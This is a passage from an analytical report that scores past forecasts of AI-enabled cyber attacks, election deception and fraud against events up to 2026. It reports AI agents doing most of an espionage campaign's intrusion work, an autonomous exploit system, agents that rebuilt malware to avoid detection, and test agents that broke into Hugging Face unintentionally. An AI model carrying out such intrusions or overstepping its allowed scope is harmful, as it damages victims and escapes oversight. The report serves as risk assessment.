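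### A numerical model of cyber attacks

The most detailed attempt to do all this for AI misuse came out in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, worked in six steps:

1. They chose nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state stealing weapons designs.
2. They divided each scenario into the number of attackers, attacks per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They split the chance of success into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.
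3. They estimated each factor without AI, using published figures and a review by one expert per scenario.
4. They chose indicators of AI's abilities: tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws.
5. They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model able to complete a given task.
6. They drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them, which gave a spread of possible annual losses instead of a single figure.

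Because the tasks were fixed beforehand, a better score by a new model leads directly to a new estimate.

One scenario shows where the numbers come from. It concerns ransomware groups of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data and then encrypt it. The estimates without AI were:

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | About 700 users of rented ransomware, narrowed down by size, target and method |
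| Attacks per group per year | 200 | A compromise between estimates of 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Nine steps, with chances from 50% to 90% |
| Cost of a successful attack | $0.8 million | Average ransom and recovery costs |

Multiplying these gives losses of about $102 million a year. Each of the nine steps has at least an even chance of success, but the attackers have to get through all of them, so their overall chance is low.

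Murray and colleagues are unusually open about how they made their guesses, so readers can find weak points. For example, they estimated 350 attacks per group by assuming that 10% of attacks succeed. Their later figure of 6.4% would have made it about 550. They also checked the result by extending the ransom payments to everyone in the trade, which gave about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported $813 million for 2024. The comparison is reassuring, although it assumes that everyone in the trade earns about the same.

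The estimates with AI are much less certain. For the same scenario with the best AI of October 2025, the middle 90% of results ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, about a 200-fold difference.

In the models, the best AI of the time increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. Losses were even higher if AI could complete all the benchmark tasks, which is probably the more relevant case by December 2026. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. No single factor explained most of the increase, though the number of attacks per attacker was never the main factor.

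Expected losses fell with AI in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the fall partly to estimates that current tools would hinder experts. They also attribute it to the estimators giving narrower ranges with AI than without it, which excluded some of the very large losses, so the fall may not mean that AI would hinder those attackers.

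An AI model made most of those estimates. The researchers approached 43 cyber security experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated only the scenario about ransomware and smaller companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the AI's.

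The human experts had trouble with the task too. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer however hard the benchmark task was. Some of the questions were also strange. No benchmark tested ransom negotiation, so the researchers used Cybench, whose cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt files but very little of how well they could negotiate.

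No data links benchmark scores to crime, so nobody can yet say whether the humans' or the AI's estimates were closer to the truth. The models also leave out any improvement in defences, and they can't estimate the risk of a type of attack that has never happened, because there is no starting value to multiply. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The models are more useful for helping two people who disagree about the total find which factor they disagree about.

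### Pooling forecasters

Averaging several people's estimates cancels some of their individual errors, as it did for the 50 intelligence analysts in Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami's experiment. It can't cancel an error they all share, such as relying on the same misleading report.

The method of averaging matters a lot when probabilities are small. Suppose three analysts put an attack's chance of success at 1%, 2% and 30%. The mean is 11% and the median is 2%, so using the mean instead of the median raises the expected number of successes more than fivefold. Asking the third analyst to explain the 30% is worthwhile before choosing a method, because that analyst may know something the others don't or may have misread the question.

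It is also better to keep each expert's estimates for the different factors together. Someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often, and averaging each factor separately hides this link. Murray and colleagues therefore took all the values in each random draw from the same expert.

The pool can now include forecasts from AI systems. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs *FutureEval*, which regularly compares forecasters on questions about topics such as science, health, geopolitics and AI. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This was effectively a tie, because if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25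 in spring 2026.

Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Pooling more bots also made the forecasts worse. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points, so it helps to choose forecasters by their past accuracy before averaging their forecasts.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is more disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI models had probably closed the gap on another test. Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that AI models had not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admitted that the sample was small. It also pointed out that Metaculus questions are all short-term. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions,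 so it has an interest in the answer.

An analyst could therefore reasonably include good AI forecasters in a pool on whether a particular kind of attack will happen within six months. The analyst has much less reason to trust them on how many undiscovered groups want to attempt it, because Metaculus can score only questions whose answers become known, and nobody may ever find out the true number of such groups.

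## Checking past forecasts of AI-enabled cyber attacks

British officials have twice called fully automated hacking unlikely, first by 2025 and then, for "advanced" attacks only, to 2027. The first forecast was right. The second may be wrong, because in November 2026 Google reported attacks that ran without anybody directing them, but it is unclear whether those attacks count as "advanced". Nobody can score most of the other cyber judgements, usually because they predict an effect of AI that nobody has measured.

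### Turning words into scores

To score a forecast made in words, the scorer first needs a number. The middle of each range on the probability yardstick is a reasonable choice, so "unlikely" (25–35%) becomes 0.30 and earns one of two Brier scores:

- If the event does not happen: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09
- If the event happens: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

"Almost certain" (95–100%) becomes 0.975, which scores 0.0006 if the event happens and 0.95 if it doesn't. One wrong "almost certain" therefore adds a larger penalty than ten correct uses of "unlikely" combined.

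### The spying campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its AI programming agent, to break into computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

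Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours looking for a way in and preparing to use it, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the next step. People also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

The attackers had good reason to check Claude's findings, because Claude often exaggerated them and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

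This is the most automated attack known from 2025, and it stopped at several points to wait for a person. The UK government's forecast that AI was unlikely to "fully automate computer hacking by 2025" was therefore right, whether "by 2025" means the start or the end of that year. An earlier, fully automated attack could still come to light, because spies keep their methods secret.

### What changed in 2026

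In May 2026 Google found criminals preparing to attack many victims at once with a zero-day exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker has not yet fixed and often doesn't know about. The exploit would have let somebody who already had a valid password get past a second security check. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes this as the first case in which the group believes an attacker developed a zero-day exploit with AI's help.

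Google's investigators had high confidence that AI was involved, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating. They warned the software's maker and think they may have stopped the attack before it began. The case shows that criminals tried to do harm this way, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report caused harm. GTG-20006, which appears to be Russian, used AI at every stage of its operations, and people stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. The group took mail records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected login tokens, which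 let someone into an account without a password, from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

Anthropic found that in most of these operations, people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Google's investigators similarly reported on 8 September that they had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

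Ten weeks later, Google's analysts found a system they called exploit_agent on an exposed server. It monitors popular web software for security fixes, works out which flaw each fix repairs, and attacks sites that have not installed the fix. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the analysts believe this was the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. The server also held data from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

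Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Some AI-written exploits failed, and the attacks often left traces that defenders could recognise. All the news coverage relies on one report from Google, which also sells security services, though the stolen data makes it hard to dismiss the case as marketing.

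### Whether people who choose targets are "in the loop"

If an attack did not count as fully automated when a person chose the target, the forecast would be almost impossible to prove wrong. Misuse requires somebody who intends harm, and that person will usually have some victim in mind, even if it is only "any website with this flaw".

A better test is whether the attack would continue if the operator left after starting it. The Chinese campaign fails this test because the agents needed approval before they broke in. Exploit_agent passes, at least for the break-in. It may not have been the first to pass, because Anthropic's September report describes agents run by GTG-50020 that looked for flaws in live websites and tried to exploit them without supervision. It is unclear whether they succeeded.

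NCSC set a higher bar in May 2025. It judged "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely to 2027, which adds two conditions.

The first is "end-to-end". Google said attackers had automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which covers finding a flaw and using it to get in. A complete attack also involves exploring the victim's network and taking something. The server held tools for some of these later steps, but it is unclear whether an AI agent or a person ran them.

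NCSC didn't define "advanced", and exploit_agent is a weak candidate for the term because it noisily attacks flaws that the software's makers have already fixed. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, told reporters that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. CyberInsider reports Google's September statement more narrowly, as saying that nobody had been seen running an automatic system to discover and exploit zero-days, and the November case doesn't contradict that version.

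On balance, the forecast has held so far, but only because of the word "advanced". Someone who considers stealing data from several organisations without supervision advanced could reasonably score the forecast as wrong.

NCSC's next sentence has proved less accurate. In it, NCSC stated without giving a probability that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". This was already inconsistent with the previous sentence, which left a 25–35% chance that they wouldn't need to. A hurried reader would probably remember the unqualified statement.

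Two forecasts of "unlikely" in a row would not be strong evidence of poor judgement, even if the event happened. If officials give an event a 30% chance in one period and another 30% in the next, the chance that it happens in at least one of them is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51%. This is only a rough guide, because the two British forecasts overlap and use different definitions. Still, they did not imply that automated hacking was a distant prospect.

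### The scores

The table covers three judgements about hacking from the UK government's 2023 assessment, every key judgement about the future from the NCSC's 2024 assessment, and two judgements from its 2025 assessment.

| Judgement | Yardstick range | What happened | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023: AI is unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025 | 25–35% | People still approved key steps in the most automated attack known | Did not happen | 0.09 |
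| UK government, 2023: AI will almost certainly enable less-skilled attackers to carry out attacks they couldn't before | 95–100% | Nobody has shown that particular attackers would have failed without AI | Cannot be judged | None |
| UK government, 2023: criminals are "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware with AI, to 2025 | None given | The assessment defines neither "novel" nor "less likely" | Cannot be judged | None |
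| NCSC, 2024: AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | 95–100% | Nobody has separated AI's effect from other causes | Cannot be judged | None |
| NCSC, 2024: the threat to 2025 comes from improvements to existing methods | None given | The known cases used familiar methods faster | Happened | None |
| NCSC, 2024: sophisticated uses are highly likely to be restricted to attackers with good data, expertise and resources | 80–90% | The one clear case from 2025 involved a well-resourced group, but one case is too few | Cannot be judged | None |
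| NCSC, 2024: more advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 | 25–35% | Anthropic detected the first clear case in September 2025 | Did not happen | 0.09 |
| NCSC, 2024: AI will almost certainly make attacks on the UK more damaging, through faster analysis of stolen data | 95–100% | AI did sort stolen data, but nobody has measured the effect on the UK | Cannot be judged | None |
| NCSC, 2024: novices' improved access will likely add to the ransomware threat over two years | 55–75% | Nobody has separated AI's effect from other causes | Cannot be judged | None |
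| NCSC, 2024: criminal and commercial markets will almost certainly make better AI-enabled capability available, "towards 2025 and beyond" | 95–100% | By 2026 brokers were selling criminals stolen access to leading AI models | Happened | 0.0006 |
| NCSC, 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | 25–35% | Exploit_agent broke into websites without supervision | Happened if this counts as advanced, otherwise still open | 0.49 if it counts |
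| NCSC, 2025: AI-enabled hacking tools will highly likely spread to more kinds of attacker | 80–90% | Anthropic found states, criminals and lone activists using similar AI systems | Happened | 0.02 |

Only three of the ten judgements from 2023 and 2024 get a score, and one of those could hardly have been wrong because it had no end date. The other two, the only ones that used "unlikely", made definite claims about things outsiders could observe, and both were right.

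The two judgements from 2025 are a biased sample, because the period they cover has not ended and only events that have already happened can be scored. NCSC's other key judgements from that year are either unresolved or so broad that almost any outcome would fit them.

The judgement about malware is ambiguous because it lacks a stated comparison. "Less likely" presumably means less likely than the scams and ransomware in the sentence before, which the UK government thought criminals were "highly likely" to accelerate with AI, but something can be less likely than that and still be probable. "Novel" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a program nobody has seen before, which a chatbot can write in a minute, or a new kind of malware, which is much harder to create.

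In 2024, NCSC assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI within two years. It gave no probability, so the assumption can't be scored, but it seems to have held. NCSC's example of such AI was a system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, and nobody had built one by January 2026. This did less to keep the forecast accurate than one might expect, because steady improvement was enough to make the Chinese campaign possible four months before the two years ended. Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, in April 2026, three months after they ended.

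### The scenarios from 2018

The eight digital scenarios that Brundage and colleagues described in 2018 have no probabilities, so they can have verdicts but no scores.

| Scenario | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Automated phishing, tailored to the victim | GTG-20006 used AI to research targets, build imitation websites and send emails | Happened |
| AI speeds up the discovery and use of software flaws | Google's zero-day case of May 2026 | Happened |
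| AI hacking tools choose targets, avoid detection and react to defenders | GTG-20006's agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it | Happened |
| Crowds of human-like bots overwhelm a website | Victims would struggle to tell this from ordinary automated traffic | Cannot be judged |
| Criminals automate routine parts of their attacks | A ShinyHunters affiliate's agents did nearly all the work in one theft | Happened |
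| AI picks out the most promising victims | Hackers used AI to map the finance, security and personnel staff of large companies | Happened |
| Attackers corrupt training data to put hidden weaknesses in AI models | A successful attack of this kind would be hard to notice | Cannot be judged |
| Attackers copy a private AI model by questioning it | AI companies secretly trained models on Claude's answers | Happened if copying abilities is enough; cannot be judged if it means recovering the model's internal settings |

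Brundage and colleagues were right about most of the directions hacking would take. But the evidence in the table comes from 2025 and 2026, so it can't show that any of the predicted attacks happened by 2023. A company that bought defences against all eight in 2018 would have had them years before some of the attacks happened, and others may still not have happened.

### Whether attacks increased

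An increase in attacks, the test NCSC proposes, can't establish that attackers are making good use of AI, because attack counts can rise and fall without attackers taking up or abandoning AI. For example, Google's count of zero-days exploited in real attacks fell from 100 in 2023 to 78 in 2024, then rose to 90 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*.

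The figures for 2026 are higher, but they don't all point the same way:

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days exploited per month (Google) | 8 on average in 2025 | 11 earlier in the year, then 22 in August |
| Flaws newly found to have been exploited (VulnCheck) | About 450 in the second half of 2025 | 495 in the first half |
| Median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its use (VulnCheck) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half |
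| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication (VulnCheck) | 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4% in the first half |

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), published by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, reports that the number of exploited flaws rose by 10% while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) reports a similar rise of 13% in exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, researchers were apparently finding flaws much faster than criminals were using them.

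The jump in August, by contrast, was probably not luck. If zero-days turned up independently at a rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would come about once in 440 months. But flaws often come in groups, so they are not fully independent. In late August, for example, attackers combined two zero-days in PaperCut, a program for managing printers.

Showing that AI caused any of this is much harder. Garrity examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had used only 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. He concludes that the danger has been exaggerated relative to the evidence so far. But his list contains only flaws that somebody publicly credited to AI, and a criminal who finds one has no reason to report it, so the 1.3% is reassuring about AI research by defenders but is little evidence of what attackers do with AI.

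Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reached a different conclusion from Garrity's, that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and exploitation. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, since Garrity's data ended in June and the sharpest rise in Google's data came in August.

Speed is the best evidence that AI made a difference. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the PaperCut flaws becoming public. A campaign that probably also used AI began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. But attackers were getting faster before AI could help them much. NCSC noted in January 2024 that the time between a fix and the first attacks was already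 shrinking, so some of the fall from 120 days to 80 might have happened without AI.

The number of exploited flaws also doesn't show how many attacks took place, because criminals can use one flaw against a single company or against thousands. Losses are even harder to attribute, because Anthropic's cases give numbers of stolen records rather than sums of money, and total losses from cyber crime include a lot of fraud that needs no break-in. It is reasonable to think that AI had increased the number of attacks by the end of 2026, but much less clear that it had done so by January of that year, when NCSC's two-year forecast period ended.

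### The wave of attacks on PHP

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

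Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. Nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

A forecast of mass exploitation within five days would therefore be marked "did not happen". A forecast for the rest of the year would need a later check, since evidence of exploitation often takes months to appear. The quiet start was mildly encouraging, because the PaperCut campaign had begun within four days.

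At least two explanations for the quiet are possible, with different implications for the next forecast. The flaws may have been too difficult for the AI models that most criminals could use, in which case a better model would bring the danger back. Or the warning may have worked, because website owners installed the fixes and closed off their sites before anybody had a reliable exploit. Those who gave the warning can point to organisations that changed what they did, unlike most forecasters who claim to have prevented an attack. Investigators could find out which explanation is right by testing whether the exploits that did work would have succeeded against typical websites as they stood on 21 October.

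### Errors about capability and errors about intent

Most mistakes in these forecasts were about capability. In 2024 NCSC expected that training AI on good data would remain crucial for cyber operations to 2025, and that only attackers with such data, expertise and money would benefit from AI in sophisticated attacks. The Chinese group had expertise and money, but it used a commercial model and mostly open-source hacking tools, and its own programming went into connecting them. NCSC had pictured attackers building a specialised model, but a general one was good enough.

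Forecasters also put too much weight on AI's unreliability. In 2025 it seemed sensible to think that people would have to stay involved, since Claude kept inventing results, but the operator of exploit_agent seems to have put up with failures. When a program attacks one website after another, a failed attempt hardly matters. Reliability matters more to a spy who has a single target and must avoid alerting it.

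The forecasters wrote less about intent, mostly because they assumed it. That was a fairly safe assumption for hacking, since plenty of people already broke into computers for money or secrets and would welcome a cheaper way to do it. There was also direct evidence of intent without capability. Google's investigators reported in September 2026 that a group with apparent links to China had tried to design an automated hacking system but had not got past trying to build it.

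Two months earlier, OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face without anyone intending it, which was evidence of the capability without the intent. A forecaster who considered these two events together in September would have had good reason to raise the 30% estimate before Google's announcement in November.

The clearest mistake about intent was failing to foresee that by 2026 many criminals would want to steal access to AI itself. NCSC left attacks on AI tools out of its 2024 assessment, and in 2025 it discussed them largely as a way into other systems. Anthropic found that several groups had come to seek only access to AI, which they often sold through brokers. Google found that some companies faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day from intruders running AI at their expense, and Matthews reports that the worst cases reached $1 million. Stealing a password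 to an AI service takes no new skill, so a forecaster who asked only what AI would enable criminals to do would have missed these thefts.

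## Checking past forecasts of AI-enabled deception, fraud and sexual abuse imagery

Forecasters worried a lot about AI-made lies in elections, but nobody has shown that such lies changed a result. They wrote much less about fake sexual images, which were already spreading when the earliest of these forecasts came out. The record on fraud is mixed. Criminals have stolen large sums by using AI to impersonate people, but few victims mention AI in their complaints.

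### What forecasters said about political deception

Brundage and colleagues listed six political scenarios in 2018, including realistic fake videos of leaders and propaganda tailored to each voter. They also warned that once people knew such fakes existed, a politician could dismiss a genuine recording as fake. They wrote that it was unclear how far automated accounts shaped public opinion.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly fluent paragraphs of English, and published only a weaker version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and fill social media with spam and abuse. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

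OpenAI never estimated the probability that GPT-2 would be misused, so its decision to withhold the model was a precaution and can't be scored as a forecast. The lack of evidence of misuse was weak reassurance, since a fake comment written by GPT-2 looks much like one written by a person. But withholding the model probably didn't prevent much harm, because two computer science graduates had published a similar one in August.

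The UK government judged in October 2023 that political risks would become "as significant as digital risks" by 2025. Three months later, the World Economic Forum's annual survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and wars between states. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb", according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

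### Volume, reach and effect

A forecast that AI will "disrupt elections" could refer to the number of fakes people make (volume), the number of people who see them (reach), or the change in what those people believe or how they vote (effect). Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others. For example, a large volume of posts has no effect if nobody reads them, and a single recording could matter a lot if it reached the right people just before a close vote.

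About two billion people could vote in national elections in 2024, so it was a good year to test the forecasts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in a database kept by the magazine WIRED. Of these, 39 involved no attempt to deceive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. Another four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception worldwide.

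Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what each deceptive fake would have cost to make without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. By that measure, AI helped the deceivers very little. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, in which "cheap fakes" made with ordinary editing were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

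The cost argument is stronger for single fakes than for large campaigns, because a few hundred dollars per video is cheap for one video but not for ten thousand. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that extra lies compete for the same limited attention, and that most people who consume them already agree with them.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, also told Parliament that it had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. It explained that there was little such material compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who saw it often shared its politics. The institute found 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections, according to Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections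 as govts ramp up regulation*. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* reports that the volume in the American presidential race was "far higher" but still moderate.

In the best-known American case, a phone call used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the January primary. A street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The call reached up to 20,000 voters, and the consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Two of the most damaging false stories of that autumn, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to hurricanes, spread with little help from AI.

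### Whether the danger was overstated

The evidence from 2024 suggests that forecasts of immediate disruption were too pessimistic. The usual reply, that the effects are slow or hard to measure, is partly right. If, hypothetically, a fake persuaded 1% of voters to switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two would change by two percentage points, enough to decide a close race. A typical poll of 1,000 people could easily miss that change, because its margin of error is about three points either way. A finding of "no conclusive evidence" is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI caused a large swing, but it does not rule out a small one.

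Sam Stockwell, who led the Turing Institute's work, said in UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024) that researchers urgently needed better access to information held by social media companies. Without it, they can count the fakes that went viral but can't easily compare people who saw them with similar people who did not.

The slow effects might include distrust. The Turing Institute still worried about declining confidence in what people see online, and a researcher quoted by PolitiFact thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties. Both concerns are plausible, but confidence in the news was falling for many other reasons. Anyone who predicts later damage should specify which measure will show it and by when, because otherwise no election could count against the forecast.

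Exaggerated warnings may themselves do harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarm about AI in elections could reduce trust in democracy and distract from other harms.

### Influence campaigns in 2025 and 2026

The results from 2024 don't show what happened later. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025), which analyzed a year with more than 100 national elections, found that the tools had already evolved rapidly. By April 2026, American campaigns were using deepfakes widely enough for The American Prospect to run an article titled *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). According to the article, most state laws on the subject only required campaigns to disclose their use of AI.

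Foreign governments also continued their influence campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that joined American arguments about AI. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that some accounts asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media sites automatically, and used invented personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that Russian accounts had promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

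The most informative account came in October, when Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI had banned Russian and Iranian users whose campaigns reached real audiences. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors. The Russians ran a sham research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know who they were working for.

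For their most successful trick, the Russians impersonated an education authority in Peru and asked schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. At least one school agreed and held an event. A Polish outlet covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found.

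| Case | Volume | Reach | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire phone call, January 2024 | One recording | Up to 20,000 voters | Not measured |
| British general election, July 2024 | 16 viral cases | Wide enough to count as viral | No evidence that the result changed |
| Iranian articles, July 2025 to October 2026 | Nearly 100 articles | About a dozen outlets, one with nearly two million Facebook followers | Not measured |
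| Iranian social media comments | Produced in batches | Few likes, views or replies | Probably slight |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Mostly material made without AI | Fact-checks, official denials and a politician's response | Not measured |

The Russian campaign reached furthest, but AI contributed surprisingly little to it. The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses, sometimes taking credit for events they had not caused. AI probably mattered more to the Iranians. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made their writing sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which such an operation would have struggled to achieve a few years earlier.

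If AI makes an article good enough for an editor to accept, the editor then distributes it for the propagandist. This slightly weakens a common argument against the alarmists, that AI helps propagandists produce more but doesn't solve their main problem, distribution. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, made that argument in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, and it fits the ignored comments well.

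### Verdicts on the political forecasts

| Scenario from 2018 | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| States use automated surveillance to suppress dissent | By 2019 Chinese police were using facial recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority | Happened |
| Realistic fake video or audio of leaders | A crude fake of President Zelensky told Ukrainian troops to surrender in 2022; the Biden call was more convincing | Happened |
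| Disinformation personalised for each voter | Private messages leave little public trace | Cannot be judged |
| AI identifies influential people, whom propagandists then approach | Propagandists did encourage an influencer, but it is unclear whether AI chose the person | Cannot be judged |
| Bots drown out real information | Plenty of automated noise, but nobody has measured whether it kept people from the facts | Cannot be judged |
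| Platforms' algorithms steer users towards or away from content to manipulate them | Outsiders can't see enough of the platforms' data | Cannot be judged |

The two scenarios that came true describe how someone uses AI, and neither requires the public to be fooled. The Zelensky video appeared within the report's five-year horizon, but hardly anyone seems to have believed it.

The UK government's judgement about political risks can't be scored, because it didn't explain how to compare financial harm with political harm. The evidence weighs somewhat against the judgement, since by the end of 2025 investigators had identified large losses from digital crime but no election that AI had changed. It is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's summary, which says that digital risks would have the highest impact to 2025. The paper made one political judgement that can be scored, which was that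 activists and lone actors would "likely" (55–75%) use generative AI for political and other purposes. They did, which gives a Brier score of 0.12, but it would have been very surprising if they hadn't.

The World Economic Forum ranked dangers by severity without giving probabilities, and its misinformation category included every kind of falsehood, with or without AI. That ranking can't be judged either, because defending it would require arguing that misinformation did more damage in 2024 and 2025 than the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

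### Voice cloning and impersonation

Forecasts of impersonation were more accurate. Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why cloned voices "could not become indistinguishable from genuine recordings", and expected people to use them to impersonate others. They also wrote that chatbots might win victims' trust through long conversations and "perhaps eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat".

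Both forecasts came true. In 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to fraudsters after a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The firm's insurer said the voice was a clone, but no recording has been published to confirm this. In January 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. The worker then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake, and made 15 transfers worth about $25 million.

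The Hong Kong case fits the forecast almost perfectly and shows what AI can add to a fraud. The worker was suspicious of the written message, but the video call removed that suspicion. Calling back on a known number would probably have stopped the fraud, however good the fakes were.

The UK government judged more broadly that criminals' use of generative AI was "highly likely" (80–90%) to accelerate the frequency and sophistication of scams, fraud and impersonation to 2025. One spectacular theft isn't enough evidence to test the claim about frequency.

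### How much loss the FBI attributes to AI

The best official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre. It was the first edition to count AI-related losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Of about a million complaints in 2025, 22,364 (2.2%) related to AI, with losses of $893 million.

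| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
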